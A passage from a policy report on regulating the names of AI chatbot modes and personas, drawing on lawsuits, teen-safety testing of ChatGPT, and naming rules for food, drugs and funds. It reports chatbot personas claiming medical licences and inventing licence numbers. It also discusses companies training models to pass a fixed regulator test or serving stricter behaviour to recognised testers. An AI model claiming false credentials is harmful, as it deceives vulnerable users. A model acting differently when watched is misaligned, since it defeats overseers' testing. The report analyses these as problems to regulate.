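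A rule that covered only persona names would have missed Emilie, because the title appeared in the description and in the conversation. A rule on titles therefore has to cover a chatbot's output, as California's does. The company then has to control the model's descriptions of itself as well as approve a list of names.

The lawsuit relies on Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) says the central question is whether an AI character can cross from roleplay into conduct that the state regulates as medicine. Pennsylvania argues that using the title and claiming the licence was unlawful in itself, even though the investigator wasn't a patient whom the chatbot had fooled.

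Character.AI could argue that a fictional psychiatrist practises medicine no more than an actor who plays one on television, though the actor doesn't ask viewers about their symptoms and offer an assessment. Still, some users want fiction, and a broad ruling could make it harder to write an interactive story with a doctor in it. A narrower order could let characters play doctors but stop them from claiming real licences or assessing the user's own health.

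Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* said that the platform had more than 20 million monthly users and that the state was seeking a preliminary injunction. It is unclear whether the court has granted the injunction.

Earlier complaints also covered Meta. In 2025, 404 Media reported that therapist characters on Instagram had invented licence numbers. A coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America then complained to the FTC and state officials about therapist characters on Character.AI and on AI Studio, Meta's tool for making characters. That August, Texas's attorney general opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI. Its result is unclear, and the FTC does not appear to have ordered either company to rename a persona.

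Other cases against Character.AI have focused more on harm to children than on the titles its chatbots use. Kentucky sued the company under the state's consumer law for exposing minors to harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several lawsuits by families. Those settlements did not resolve whether a company may call a chatbot a therapist.

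### A denial inside the name

The name "Unlicensed Therapist" in Grok still implies that the persona is a therapist, while "Not a Therapist" rules that out but keeps the word. The FTC's cases on trade names found that a qualifier that contradicts a name can make it confusing, though many people would read both of these names as jokes.

Users can hardly miss a denial in the name, which gives it a clear advantage over a disclaimer elsewhere. Character.AI's "Therapist" character opened conversations by claiming to be a licensed counsellor, while small print at the bottom of the screen told users that it was AI and that they should treat its words as fiction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the California Psychological Association's view that this disclaimer was inadequate. The association's members had tested a similar bot and found that it responded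 poorly to suicidal statements, but their tests didn't measure what ordinary users understood from the small print. Psychologists also have a professional interest in who may use their title.

Users who see a prominent "Not a Therapist" label learn that no professional is responsible for the advice, but they may still expect the conversation to be confidential or the persona to recognise an emergency. The California committee pointed out that companies such as Character.AI don't have to follow the medical privacy laws that bind doctors. A label such as "Not a Therapist: chats aren't confidential" would give users information they might not have.

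The denial probably protects xAI more than it informs users, who already know that Grok is an AI product. Most would also guess that it has no licence. The denial lets xAI argue that it never claimed a qualification, which could matter in California and Nevada. That argument would be much weaker if the persona claimed a licence during the conversation, as Emilie allegedly did.

xAI could have avoided the problem by calling the persona "Good Listener". Keeping "therapist" in the name may just have been for the joke, but the word also tells people looking for therapy that they've found something like it. To learn whether the denial works, researchers could offer the same persona as "Therapist", "Not a Therapist" and "Good Listener". They would ask people whether it had a licence, whether their messages were confidential and what it would do in an emergency, and then measure how much personal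 information they shared. If people told "Not a Therapist" as much as they told "Therapist", the denial would have done little to change their behaviour.

### People who rely on these personas

Use of these personas is heavy, but the available figures don't measure how many people mistake them for professionals. In a press release from the Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), the president of the California Psychological Association cited more than 207 million interactions with Character.AI's "psychologist". One user can account for hundreds of interactions, so the number of people must be much smaller. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, which includes emotional support and conversations about mental health. Most of that use may not involve a persona with a professional title.

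Safety varies even among products built for mental health. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes a test of five AI therapy apps with more than 3,100 exchanges. The testers rated one of the most popular apps an "unacceptable" risk but also found a safer design.

People may rely on a therapist persona without believing it is licensed. It costs little or nothing, it's available at night, and some users can't get an appointment with a human therapist. A better disclaimer would not help these users much, because they already know what they are using. They would benefit more from a conduct rule, such as one requiring the persona to direct suicidal users to a helpline.

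### The adult mode that never launched

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The company delayed the feature and then shelved it in March 2026. In September, A Crítica reported that OpenAI was still considering the idea but had kept ChatGPT's limits on erotic content.

"Adult mode" was an informal name for a feature that OpenAI planned but did not launch. A naming rule could have stopped OpenAI from using the name, but not the press or the public. If OpenAI had launched the feature as "Mature", many people would probably have kept calling it adult mode.

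The word "adult" promises adults that ChatGPT will write sexual material and suggests to parents that children can't use the mode. OpenAI could keep the first promise by relaxing the model's limits, but keeping the second depends on how well the company can identify children.

Small error rates matter for a product as large as ChatGPT, which OpenAI says has more than a billion weekly users. If 5% of a billion users were aged 13 to 17 and the age check mistook one in ten of them for adults, five million teenagers would have access to the mode. Both percentages are invented, but they show how "adult" could be a poor description of who gets in even when the check is right 90% of the time.

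A stricter age check would exclude more teenagers, but it would also misclassify more adults or make them prove their age. A company that launches such a mode should publish how often its check mistakes teenagers for adults and adults for teenagers, because people can't learn either rate from the mode's name.

### What OpenAI offered teenagers

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised "stronger built-in safety protections" and described the product as built for learning. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, explains that the product is a collection of settings, instructions, filters and interface features, not a separate app or model. ChatGPT turns these on when a user gives an age from 13 to 17 or when OpenAI's system estimates that the user is under 18.

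OpenAI's rules for this mode block sexual role-play. OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to avoid romantic talk, not to foster emotional dependence, and not to suggest that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set Quiet Hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. OpenAI also alerts these parents to some dangerous conversations.

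OpenAI seems to have designed the "For Teens" settings with teenagers in mind, and the name could simply mean that. But a parent who reads it beside a promise of stronger protections could reasonably take it as the much bigger claim that ChatGPT is now safe enough for a 13-year-old.

In *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), written before it had tested the product, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute called distinct, age-appropriate versions the right direction. It also warned that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

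### More than 4,000 prompts

In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. The institute's testers had sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the teen mode launched in August and half after. They repeated the same prompts on similar accounts to see what the mode had changed. OpenAI may also have updated the underlying model during those months, so the teen mode didn't necessarily cause the differences in ChatGPT's responses.

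ChatGPT reliably refused requests for explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting. It was less consistent in refusing subtler role-play. For example, it answered as a partner when a tester asked, "Are you cheating on me?"

The institute was more critical of how ChatGPT handled crises. Before testing, three psychiatrists selected 201 prompts that they thought warranted a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies to those prompts included each kind of help.

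| Reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any resource (hotline, professional or general medical help) | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute's finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals comes from the 74% figure. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be chance, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. The fall in hotline referrals is about 20 prompts, which is harder to attribute to chance, and it was concentrated in a few topics. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression, but rose from 4% to 58% for prompts about substance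 use.

Whether ChatGPT passes depends heavily on which kind of help counts. It would nearly pass a test that required 95% of replies to mention a trusted adult, but would fail badly if 95% had to name a hotline. The institute set a 95% threshold for the five most severe harms, and ChatGPT missed it on three of them. On suicide and self-harm, it gave some resource in 88% of cases both before and after the launch. That is below the threshold, but it doesn't show that the teen mode made things worse.

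More referrals aren't always better. The institute's experts judged that none of its 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. A teenager who sees a helpline after every question about concentrating may stop reading it.

### Alerts and homework

The institute also tested the parental alerts by linking each of more than a dozen new teenage accounts to a parent's account and holding conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The parents' accounts received no alerts. Another linked account, which testers had used for hundreds of prompts over several weeks after the launch, produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic.

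The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a single conversation is. OpenAI's explanation was that alerts can't work until the two accounts have been linked for about three hours. The institute found that it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for longer, but it stood by its interpretation.

OpenAI's explanation could account for silence on the newer links, but not on the accounts that testers had linked for longer. The evidence still doesn't establish that account history matters, because an account with weeks of history has usually had a working link for weeks too. To tell these explanations apart, testers could link new accounts, leave them unused for a day, and then start the same conversations. Under either explanation, parents face a gap in protection. A family that links accounts during an emergency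 could go unprotected for the first few hours. OpenAI updated its help page to mention the delay only after the institute's tests.

The homework features have a different problem, because they sometimes worked as OpenAI intended but not as a parent might expect. During Study Hours, ChatGPT adds "@study" to the start of each message, but a teenager can delete it and get a complete answer. With the tutoring mode off, ChatGPT usually suggested that mode first but still completed all 80 test assignments, compared with about 80% before the launch.

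*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it deliberately lets teenagers leave the tutoring mode. The company had consulted education experts and teenagers and wanted something more flexible than a parental lock. Its launch post had accurately described Study Hours as times when the mode is on "by default", but the institute reasonably worried that parents would expect more control than that.

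### OpenAI's other objections

OpenAI also disputed the institute's test of age prediction. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds but behaved like young adolescents. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and mentioned middle school, puberty and being 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but it never switched an account to the teen mode.

According to Fried, OpenAI replied that it deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks to estimate an age, with some extra protections in the meantime. The seven-day test was therefore too short to show that the system would never have worked. But it suggests that a child who lies about their age could spend a week or more without the full protections.

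OpenAI also pointed to its own larger dataset, which showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period. That could be consistent with the institute's results. Real teenagers write different messages from the testers', and ChatGPT may have displayed more hotlines because more teenagers were using it or more of them were in distress. The share of serious crises in which ChatGPT displays a hotline would be a better measure.

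Neither side is fully independent. OpenAI is defending its product. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) disclosed that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose services it evaluates, though this evidently didn't prevent a harsh rating. A bigger weakness is that the institute did not calculate how often its scorers agreed, even though they had to judge whether replies were adequate. It did share a draft with OpenAI and correct some facts before publication.

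### Borrowing "PG-13" from the cinema

Meta tried to make its age label clearer by borrowing a US film rating that parents already knew. In October 2025, it announced that teenagers' Instagram accounts would follow standards guided by "PG-13", which warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. Meta also applied the idea to its AI characters, which were not supposed to give teenagers replies that would be out of place in a PG-13 film.

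The Motion Picture Association, the film industry group that runs the ratings, demanded that Meta stop. It called the comparison "literally false and highly misleading". It also objected that Meta relied heavily on automated systems, while a panel of parents rates films. Meta replied that it had never claimed to have the association's approval.

The association has a commercial reason to protect its rating, but its objection is fair, especially for chatbots. A panel can watch a whole film before rating it, and every audience sees the same film. A chatbot writes something new in each conversation, so testers can only sample its replies and estimate how often they break the standard. "PG-13" also mainly concerns what appears on screen, while several of the institute's complaints about ChatGPT concerned what it left out, such as a hotline number.

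The owner of "PG-13" has a reason to object when a company misuses it. Any company can put "for Teens" on a chatbot, because no organisation has the same control over those words.

### Checking a licence and testing a claim

Pennsylvania could check whether Emilie's licence number was valid in the state. But that check can show only that a persona made a false claim about its status. A persona that stops claiming to be a psychiatrist may still give the same advice about medication.

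Testing how a "for Teens" mode behaves can reveal bad advice whatever the mode is called. Someone first has to decide which harms to test for, what counts as an adequate reply, how many failures to allow and how old the imagined teenager is. The institute found no detectable difference between how ChatGPT treated 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. In matched tests, its replies about mental health became harder to read after the launch, rising from roughly an eighth-grade level to nearly a tenth-grade one. Replies at that level might confuse a 13-year-old even if they suit a 17-year-old, so a single pass mark for "Teens" could hide a failure for the youngest users.

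The results can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August but launched them only on 10 September, so a test in early September and another in late September would have examined different products with the same name. A regulator that wanted "for Teens" to have a fixed meaning would have to repeat the test after major updates and keep some prompts secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass.

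A company could make a narrower claim that is easier to check, such as "blocks explicit role-play". The institute's results suggest that this claim would be accurate for ChatGPT. Parents would learn less from it than they want to know, but they would be less likely to assume that the setting also alerts them when their child is in danger.

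## How do regulators control names in food, medicine and finance, and would it work for AI?

Regulators of food, medicine and investment funds make companies meet conditions before they can use certain names. US food law sets numerical limits for words such as "light". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a drug's brand name before the drug goes on sale. US and EU rules require funds to hold investments that match their names. Each system could be a model for regulating the names of AI modes. The best evidence of how companies respond comes from funds, many of which changed their names without changing the product.

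### When a cheesecake is "light"

The FDA's *Food Labeling* (1993) defined "light" for food, along with "free", "low", "lean" and several other words, though "light" never had an official definition on cigarettes. The current text, eCFR's *Nutrient content claims for "light" or "lite"*, compares a product with a reference food, such as the company's regular version. If at least half of the product's calories come from fat, it must have at least 50% less fat than the reference food. Otherwise, it needs either a third fewer calories or 50% less fat.

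The regulation's example is a "lite" cheesecake with 200 calories and 4 grams of fat per serving, compared with 300 calories and 8 grams in the regular one. Fat supplies about 18% of the lite cake's calories, so either the one-third cut in calories or the one-half cut in fat would be enough to justify the claim. The company must also state both reductions, and what it is comparing the cake with, right next to the most prominent "light" claim.

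Other provisions cover other meanings of "light". Soy sauce has little fat to remove, so it can be called "light" if it has half the usual sodium. A company can write "light in color" if "color" is printed at least half as large as "light". "Light brown sugar" needs no reduction, because people have long used the phrase for that food. A similar exception could let an AI company keep an odd name if it shows that users understand it.

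This system works partly because a laboratory can measure the fat and calories in a food, and the result doesn't depend on who eats it. But how often a chatbot refuses depends on how the user asks, just as the amount of smoke a person inhales from a cigarette depends on how hard they puff.

### Drug names before the drug goes on sale

The FDA's *Best Practices in Developing Proprietary Names for Human Prescription Drug Products* (2020) explains how the agency reviews brand names. The guidance isn't binding, but federal law prohibits false or misleading drug labels, and the name is part of the label. The FDA makes a tentative decision on the name early in its review of the drug and a final one when it approves the drug.

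Part of the review checks for names that people could confuse. Software scores how similar a proposed name is to existing ones in spelling and sound, and nearly identical names usually score 70% or higher. The guidance describes a patient who took digoxin instead of diltiazem because companies in different countries sold the two drugs under the same name, Dilacor.

The FDA also looks for names that overstate what a drug does. It would object to a name that contains or sounds like "cure" if the drug only treats the symptoms of a chronic disease. When a company checks for such problems itself, the FDA recommends doing so separately from the check for name confusion, so that neither check biases the other.

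The rules on modifiers are the most relevant to AI modes. A modifier is a short addition to a brand name, such as "XR" for a version that releases the drug slowly. The FDA asks whether the modifier is accurate, whether there is evidence that doctors and patients understand it, and what could happen if someone misreads it or leaves it out. It prefers familiar modifiers. It generally discourages numbers because a "3" could look like an instruction to dispense three tablets.

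Claude Code's "dontAsk" would probably do badly on these questions, since users could easily take it for permission to proceed. Replacing "Spicy" with "Level 3" could also confuse users, who wouldn't know whether a higher level was stricter or looser.

Companies find it hard to get drug names approved. Fish & Richardson's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on "Best Practices" for Pharmaceutical Trademarks* (2014) put the rejection rate at about one third. Won's *FDA Issues New Guidance on Drug Naming* called the process "notoriously unpredictable". Lawyers wrote both pieces for the industry, but a high rejection rate is plausible when a name must differ from thousands of others.

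### Funds that must match their names

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its rule on fund names in 2001. Vedder Price's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Fund Names Rule* explains that the rule prohibited names suggesting that the US government had approved or guaranteed a fund. If a name suggested an industry, country or region, the fund also had to adopt a policy of investing at least 80% of its assets in it under normal circumstances.

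In 2023, the SEC extended the 80% requirement to more fund names, including those with words such as "growth" or "ESG" (environmental, social and governance). Large fund groups had to comply by 11 June 2026, and groups with less than $1 billion have until 11 December (SEC, Federal Register, 2026).

The SEC has already begun to retreat from parts of the 2023 changes. The changes also required funds to report how they defined the words in their names and which holdings counted towards the 80%. The SEC postponed this reporting until at least November 2027 and proposed dropping it. ESG Post's *SEC extends 'names rule' compliance deadlines to 2027 and 2028* reported that the agency's chair, Paul Atkins, had the wider rule under review. In ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Updates FAQ on Controversial Fund Names Rule* (2026), a compliance consultant said she expected a less strict reading of the 80% requirement.

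A fund can meet the 80% threshold and still have a misleading name. K&L Gates' *What's in a Fund Name?* notes that the SEC would consider a name misleading if the other 20% of the assets were materially inconsistent with it. An AI rule would need the same principle. If a "Kids Mode" blocked 95% of sexual requests but answered the rest with extremely explicit material, its name would still mislead parents.

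The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published its guidelines on sustainability terms in fund names in May 2024 and gave existing funds until 21 May 2025 to comply. ESMA (2025) describes an implicit hierarchy in which stronger words carry stricter conditions. A fund with any of these terms in its name must use at least 80% of its investments to meet its stated environmental, social or sustainability goals. Funds that use words such as "social" must also exclude tobacco companies and makers of controversial weapons. Funds that use environmental words must meet those conditions and exclude companies that earn more than a set share of revenue from fossil fuels, such as 1% from coal. A fund called "sustainable" must also put at least half of its money into sustainable investments. An AI regulator could likewise set stricter conditions for a mode called "Kids" than for one called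 "Filtered".

### Names that moved money

Fund names affect how people invest, and the evidence for this is stronger than what most of the opinion surveys on AI labels provide. *Changing Names with Style* (Cooper, Gulen and Rau, 2005) studied US mutual funds that changed their names to match a fashionable investment style. Over the following year, these funds attracted extra inflows averaging 28%, but their performance did not improve. The increase was similar whether or not a fund's holdings matched its new name, so investors seem to have responded to the name rather than a change in holdings.

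More recent estimates are smaller. ESMA's *Fund names* (2025) examined 1,554 cases between 2016 and 2024 in which EU funds added an ESG term to their names. The change brought in extra money worth about 8.9% of the fund's assets over the first year. Environmental terms brought in 16%, while social, governance and sustainability terms had no consistent effect. The researchers accounted for each fund's past returns, size, carbon intensity and ESG rating, but couldn't rule out that marketing campaigns accompanying the new names contributed to the increase.

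*Renaming with Purpose* (Gibbon, Derwall and colleagues, 2023) found mixed evidence that ESG names attracted money, although the effect appeared significant for funds based in Europe. According to ESMA, the paper also found that managers improved their funds' ESG performance after renaming them. Some name changes may therefore signal a real change in the fund.

An Israeli rule provides a cleaner test because the regulator imposed the new names. From 2010, certain bond funds had to add an exclamation mark to their names if they were allowed to hold more in high-yield corporate bonds than in shares. As the journalist Levingston reported, the mark didn't change the funds' fundamentals or the information available to investors. *The exclamation mark of Cain* (Mugerman, Steinberg and Wiener, 2022) found that the mark significantly reduced net flows into these funds, because retail investors became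 warier.

The marked funds then took on more of the risk the regulator had wanted to highlight. Perhaps managers felt they had little left to lose once their funds were marked. A company that has to label a mode "Reduced safeguards" might reason the same way and loosen the safeguards further.

These results probably overstate how much a mode's name matters to AI users. Someone choosing among thousands of similar funds may know little besides their names, and may wait years to find out whether the choice was good. AI users can check almost immediately what kind of content a mode produces, though not how often it fails to recognize that a user is in crisis.

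### How funds responded to the rules

The SEC's 2001 rule didn't stop funds from using new names to attract money. *It's all in the name* (Espenlaub, ul Haq and Khurshed, 2017) found that name changes with no fundamental reason remained widespread after the rule. Investors still put more money into the renamed funds, which later underperformed as a group.

ESMA's guidelines had clearer effects on names. ESMA collected notices that the 25 largest EU fund managers had sent to shareholders about the guidelines. The notices covered 924 funds, of which 64% changed their names and 56% changed their investment policies; some did both. Among the renamed funds, 61% removed every ESG term and another 21% switched to a term with easier conditions, for instance from "Sustainable" to "ESG".

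That sample includes only funds whose managers had announced a response, so it exaggerates the effect on the whole market. Morningstar Sustainalytics, a research firm, counted at least 880 renamed funds by mid-May 2025, or 19% of those the guidelines covered. Of these, 508 had dropped ESG terms, 304 had swapped one term for another, and 68 had added one. Morningstar (2025) estimated that the number of funds with ESG names had fallen by only about 8%. ESMA cites a later Morningstar estimate of 1,450 renamed funds, or 30%.

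ESMA found that funds with any holdings in the restricted fossil-fuel companies were about 60% more likely to change their names than funds with none. Each additional percentage point of such holdings raised the probability by about two percentage points.

Renaming made the remaining names more accurate without anyone having to sell an investment. Funds with environmental or sustainability terms in their names had held €17.4 billion in restricted fossil-fuel companies. Funds holding €11.5 billion of this changed their names, which alone cut the total to €5.9 billion. Morningstar's analysts similarly found that most strategies had remained intact among the 132 funds they looked at, as Mitra (2025) reported in *Esma ESG rules prompt fund name changes*.

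Funds that kept their ESG terms cut their fossil-fuel holdings by more than 40%, or about €5 billion, while those that dropped the terms sold very little. But ESMA cautions that part of the decline came from investors withdrawing money from the funds that kept the terms, and that the decline seems to have started before the final guidelines. The guidelines may have improved some portfolios, but the evidence that they changed fund names is much stronger.

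### Four designs for AI modes

The table turns these systems into four possible rules for AI modes. The percentages are only examples.

| Design | Closest model | Possible rule for AI modes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of barred words | SEC ban on names that suggest government approval | No mode may use "Licensed" or "Government Approved" | Companies choose another word |
| Defined terms | "Light" food and the 80% rule | "Kids" only if the mode blocks 95% of sexual requests in an official test | Tests go out of date |
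| Review before release | Drug brand names | An agency approves each name before launch | Slow, and approved names can become inaccurate |
| Standard description | Figures beside "light" on food | Any name, with a plain description in fixed wording beside it | Users may ignore it |

A list of banned words suits words that would be false on every product. No chatbot has a medical licence, so banning "Licensed" wouldn't rule out any accurate names. A ban on "Safe" would be harder to justify, because the word may be accurate for some modes.

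Of these approaches, reviewing names before release suits AI modes worst. The FDA can review a drug's name while it reviews the drug, but AI modes generally don't go through an approval process that could include a name review. Approvals would also go out of date as the modes changed.

A standard description avoids arguments over the name. xAI could keep "Spicy" and add "Generates nudity. Does not show helpline messages." That would cover more than any of the short names. It might still fail to inform users, as browsers' explanations of private mode often do. The Israeli exclamation mark suggests that a standard signal works better when it is very short and part of the name, though users can't learn from a single mark what kind of risk to expect.

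### A draft definition of "reduced safeguards"

Definitions and descriptions work well together, because the same test can determine when the description has to appear and what it contains. A rule for chatbots might read as follows:

*A mode has "reduced safeguards" if, in any category of the official test, its rate of protective replies is at least one third lower than the default mode's.*

A protective reply is a refusal or, if the user is in distress, a reply that includes a helpline. Suppose the test has 1,000 messages, 250 in each of four categories, and produces these invented results.

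| Category | Default mode | "Spicy" mode | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 90% | 20% | 78% |
| Graphic violence | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Drugs and dangerous activities | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| Users in distress | 80% | 40% | 50% |

The mode exceeds the limit in two categories, so the company would have to add the description. Following the cheesecake example, it could read "Reduced safeguards: refuses 20% of sexual requests (default 90%) and gives a helpline in 40% of crises (default 80%)."

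The definition applies to each category separately because an average could hide a serious change. If a mode matched the default in every category except helplines, where the rate fell from 80% to 40%, distressed users would get half as many helpline messages. But the mode's average would fall only from about 81% to 71%, a 12% reduction, which is far below the limit.

Regulators would have to specify when AI companies must use the name "Reduced safeguards", because few would choose it. Food companies want to call their products "light", so regulators only have to limit when they may.

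That gives companies a perverse incentive to weaken their default mode to avoid the description. If the default refused only 29% of sexual requests, "Spicy" at 20% would be just 31% lower and would pass in that category. If the default's helpline rate were lowered to 59%, "Spicy" would be within the other limit too. The product would then have worse protection overall and no warning. To prevent this, the rule could also require the description for any mode, including the default, that scores below 50% in a category. Food law does something similar for ready meals, which can generally be called "light" only if they meet fixed limits for fat or calories.

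Someone also has to choose the messages, and a high refusal rate isn't always good. A mode for nurses might answer more questions about drug doses because its users need the answers, and labeling it "Reduced safeguards" would make it sound more dangerous than it is.

### What updates and gaming would do to it

Chance alone would cause some wrong results. With the default at 80%, a mode needs the description if it scores 53.3% or less. A mode with a true rate of 55% for graphic violence should therefore just pass. But if each of its 250 replies independently had a 55% chance of being protective, it would still fail about three tests in ten. Testing each message several times would reduce this problem but cost more.

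Updates would make the results even less stable. If an update raised the mode's helpline rate from 40% to 55% and the next lowered it to 50%, a requirement based only on that category would disappear and then return. Users would probably start ignoring a description that kept changing.

Fund rules offer a partial solution. BDO's *Changes to the SEC's "Names Rule" Will Affect Registered Funds* explains that funds must keep records of quarterly reviews of their holdings and of any departure from the 80% policy. An AI company could similarly test its modes every quarter and after major updates. To avoid repeatedly adding and removing the description, regulators could require it once a test shows a one-third reduction, and keep requiring it until two consecutive tests show a reduction of less than one quarter. In the helpline example, the mode would have to exceed 60% twice in a row before the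 company could remove the description.

A company could also train its model to pass a fixed test. To make that harder, the regulator could publish half the test messages so that companies understood the standard, keep the other half secret, and replace some of them each quarter. If the two halves were equally difficult and a mode refused 90% of the published sexual requests but only 20% of the secret ones, the gap would be evidence that the company had trained the model to pass the test.

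Even with secrecy, the test could miss failures like Good Rudi's in long conversations, because it uses single messages. A company might also recognise the regulator's accounts and give them a stricter version. Testers would need to use ordinary accounts, hold some long conversations, and test the product that people actually use. The label should still give the date of the test, because the percentages would describe only the version tested.

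### Substitutes, costs and candid names

Substitution is a serious problem whether regulators bar words or define them. Fund managers found replacements, as cigarette companies did with colours. Almost half of the funds that dropped all ESG terms adopted "Screened", "Select", "Scored", "Advanced" or "Committed", and ESMA worries that some of these words still suggest ESG features. US food rules try to limit such evasion by covering variations of a defined word. In a 2002 copy from GPO, the US government's publisher, the rules allow spellings such as "hi" and "lo" only if they aren't misleading. This approach works for respellings such as "lite" but would do little about a symbol such as a chilli pepper.

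The best reply is to make the duty to describe a mode depend on what the mode does. If test results determine whether a description is required, the company gains nothing by changing "Spicy" to "Bold", because the same sentence has to appear beside either name. The company could still make the description less noticeable, so the rule should specify its size and position, as food law does for some qualifiers.

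Cost is a stronger objection to review before release than to testing. The SEC estimated that the reporting part of its rule would cost about $6,185 per fund each year. Suppose that testing under the draft definition takes reviewers one minute for each of 2,000 replies, half from the default and half from the permissive mode, at $40 an hour. One round would cost about $1,300, and 26 rounds a year about $35,000. A large AI company could easily afford that, but a two-person startup might not be able to. The regulator could exempt small products or run the tests itself, but an exemption would leave some of the riskiest apps without a description.

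A naming rule could also remove names that help users. A cautious official might reject "Unhinged" and "--dangerously-skip-permissions" because they sound alarming or unserious, although both warn users what to expect. Companies would then have a reason to submit dull names such as "Custom". A rule could avoid this by restricting only reassuring names, such as "Safe" and "Kids", and allowing candid or joking ones. If "Unhinged" didn't tell users enough, a description beside it would add the missing details while keeping the warning.

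### Changing the name instead of the product

The objection that naming rules distract from conduct rules is harder to answer. Regulators have limited staff, and a dispute over whether "Spicy" is too mild could take up time they might otherwise spend testing whether the mode generates undressed images of real women. Companies may also prefer a naming rule because a new name is cheaper than a better filter. ESMA's figures show how renaming can substitute for a change in conduct, since most of the apparent improvement from renaming came from fossil-fuel investments that ended up under other names.

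For funds, that can be a good result. The guidelines are mainly meant to keep investors from buying something they don't want, and an accurate name does this even if the holdings stay the same. But an accurate name would not help the victim of a sexual deepfake, who never chose the mode and may never see what it is called.

Food and drug regulators don't rely on names to keep unsafe products off the market. The FDA rejects misleading drug names, but a suitable name won't get an unsafe drug approved. An AI regulator could likewise ban the most harmful outputs first, then use descriptions to inform adults about differences they may reasonably choose between. The same tests could support both rules, so enforcing the naming rule would take less time away from enforcing the ban. If xAI's "Spicy" mode failed a test on undressing real people, the regulator could order xAI to fix it, however the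 mode was described.

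## Would free speech and consumer law allow a rule on mode names?

A naming rule controls what a company says about its own product, so in the United States a company could challenge it under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts would probably let regulators require a short factual statement beside a mode's name. They might accept a narrowly written ban on calling untested modes "Safe", but would probably strike down a ban on "Spicy". EU consumer law already covers misleading names, and EU lawmakers have more freedom than US lawmakers to prohibit particular words.

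### How US courts review limits on commercial speech

Commercial speech is, roughly, speech that proposes a sale, and it has less protection than political or artistic speech. The main test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. A court asks four questions:

1. Is the speech about something lawful, and not misleading? If it is misleading or promotes something illegal, the government can ban it.
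2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no broader than necessary?

New York's ban failed on the fourth question because it covered even advertisements for efficient appliances. Saving energy was a good enough reason for the ban, and fewer advertisements would plausibly have helped.

Rules that make a company add information face an easier test, from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs. Under this test, the government can require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Several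 appeals courts also accept reasons other than preventing deception.

In *NIFLA* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed the exception. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients about free or cheap abortions from the state. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about someone else's services and a controversial subject. The Court also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centres state that they were unlicensed. That notice was factual and about the centres themselves, but California had not shown that people were confused, and a two-word billboard would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

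These tests apply if a mode's name is commercial speech. A company might argue that "Unhinged" is a fictional character's name, and so part of a fully protected creative work. That argument is more plausible for a persona than for a setting such as "Safe Mode", and it is weaker when the name appears in an advertisement.

### Optometrists in Texas

The closest Supreme Court case on names is *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), which upheld a Texas law against practising optometry under a trade name. Rogers, an optometrist, had used the name "Texas State Optical" for 82 shops. A Texas court had earlier found that the advertising implied that he or one of his brothers was present at each office, though they had never been inside some of the offices.

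Justice Powell, writing for seven justices on this point, reasoned that a trade name has no meaning until the public associates it with a price or quality. Its owner can exploit those associations, for example by keeping a shop's name after its best optometrist leaves or changing the name after a scandal.

AI companies can similarly keep the name "Kids Mode" after an update weakens the filter, or rename a mode after bad publicity. But *Friedman* would not support every naming rule, for two reasons. Texas had years of evidence of deception, which no state yet has for mode names. Powell also thought the law placed little burden on optometrists, because they could still advertise their services and prices in plain words. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that the state was suppressing valuable information.

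"Safe" and "Explicit" also differ from "Texas State Optical" because they mean something the first time a user sees them. A court would probably treat them more like ordinary statements about the product, which the government can restrict if misleading but not if accurate.

### Supplements and disclaimers

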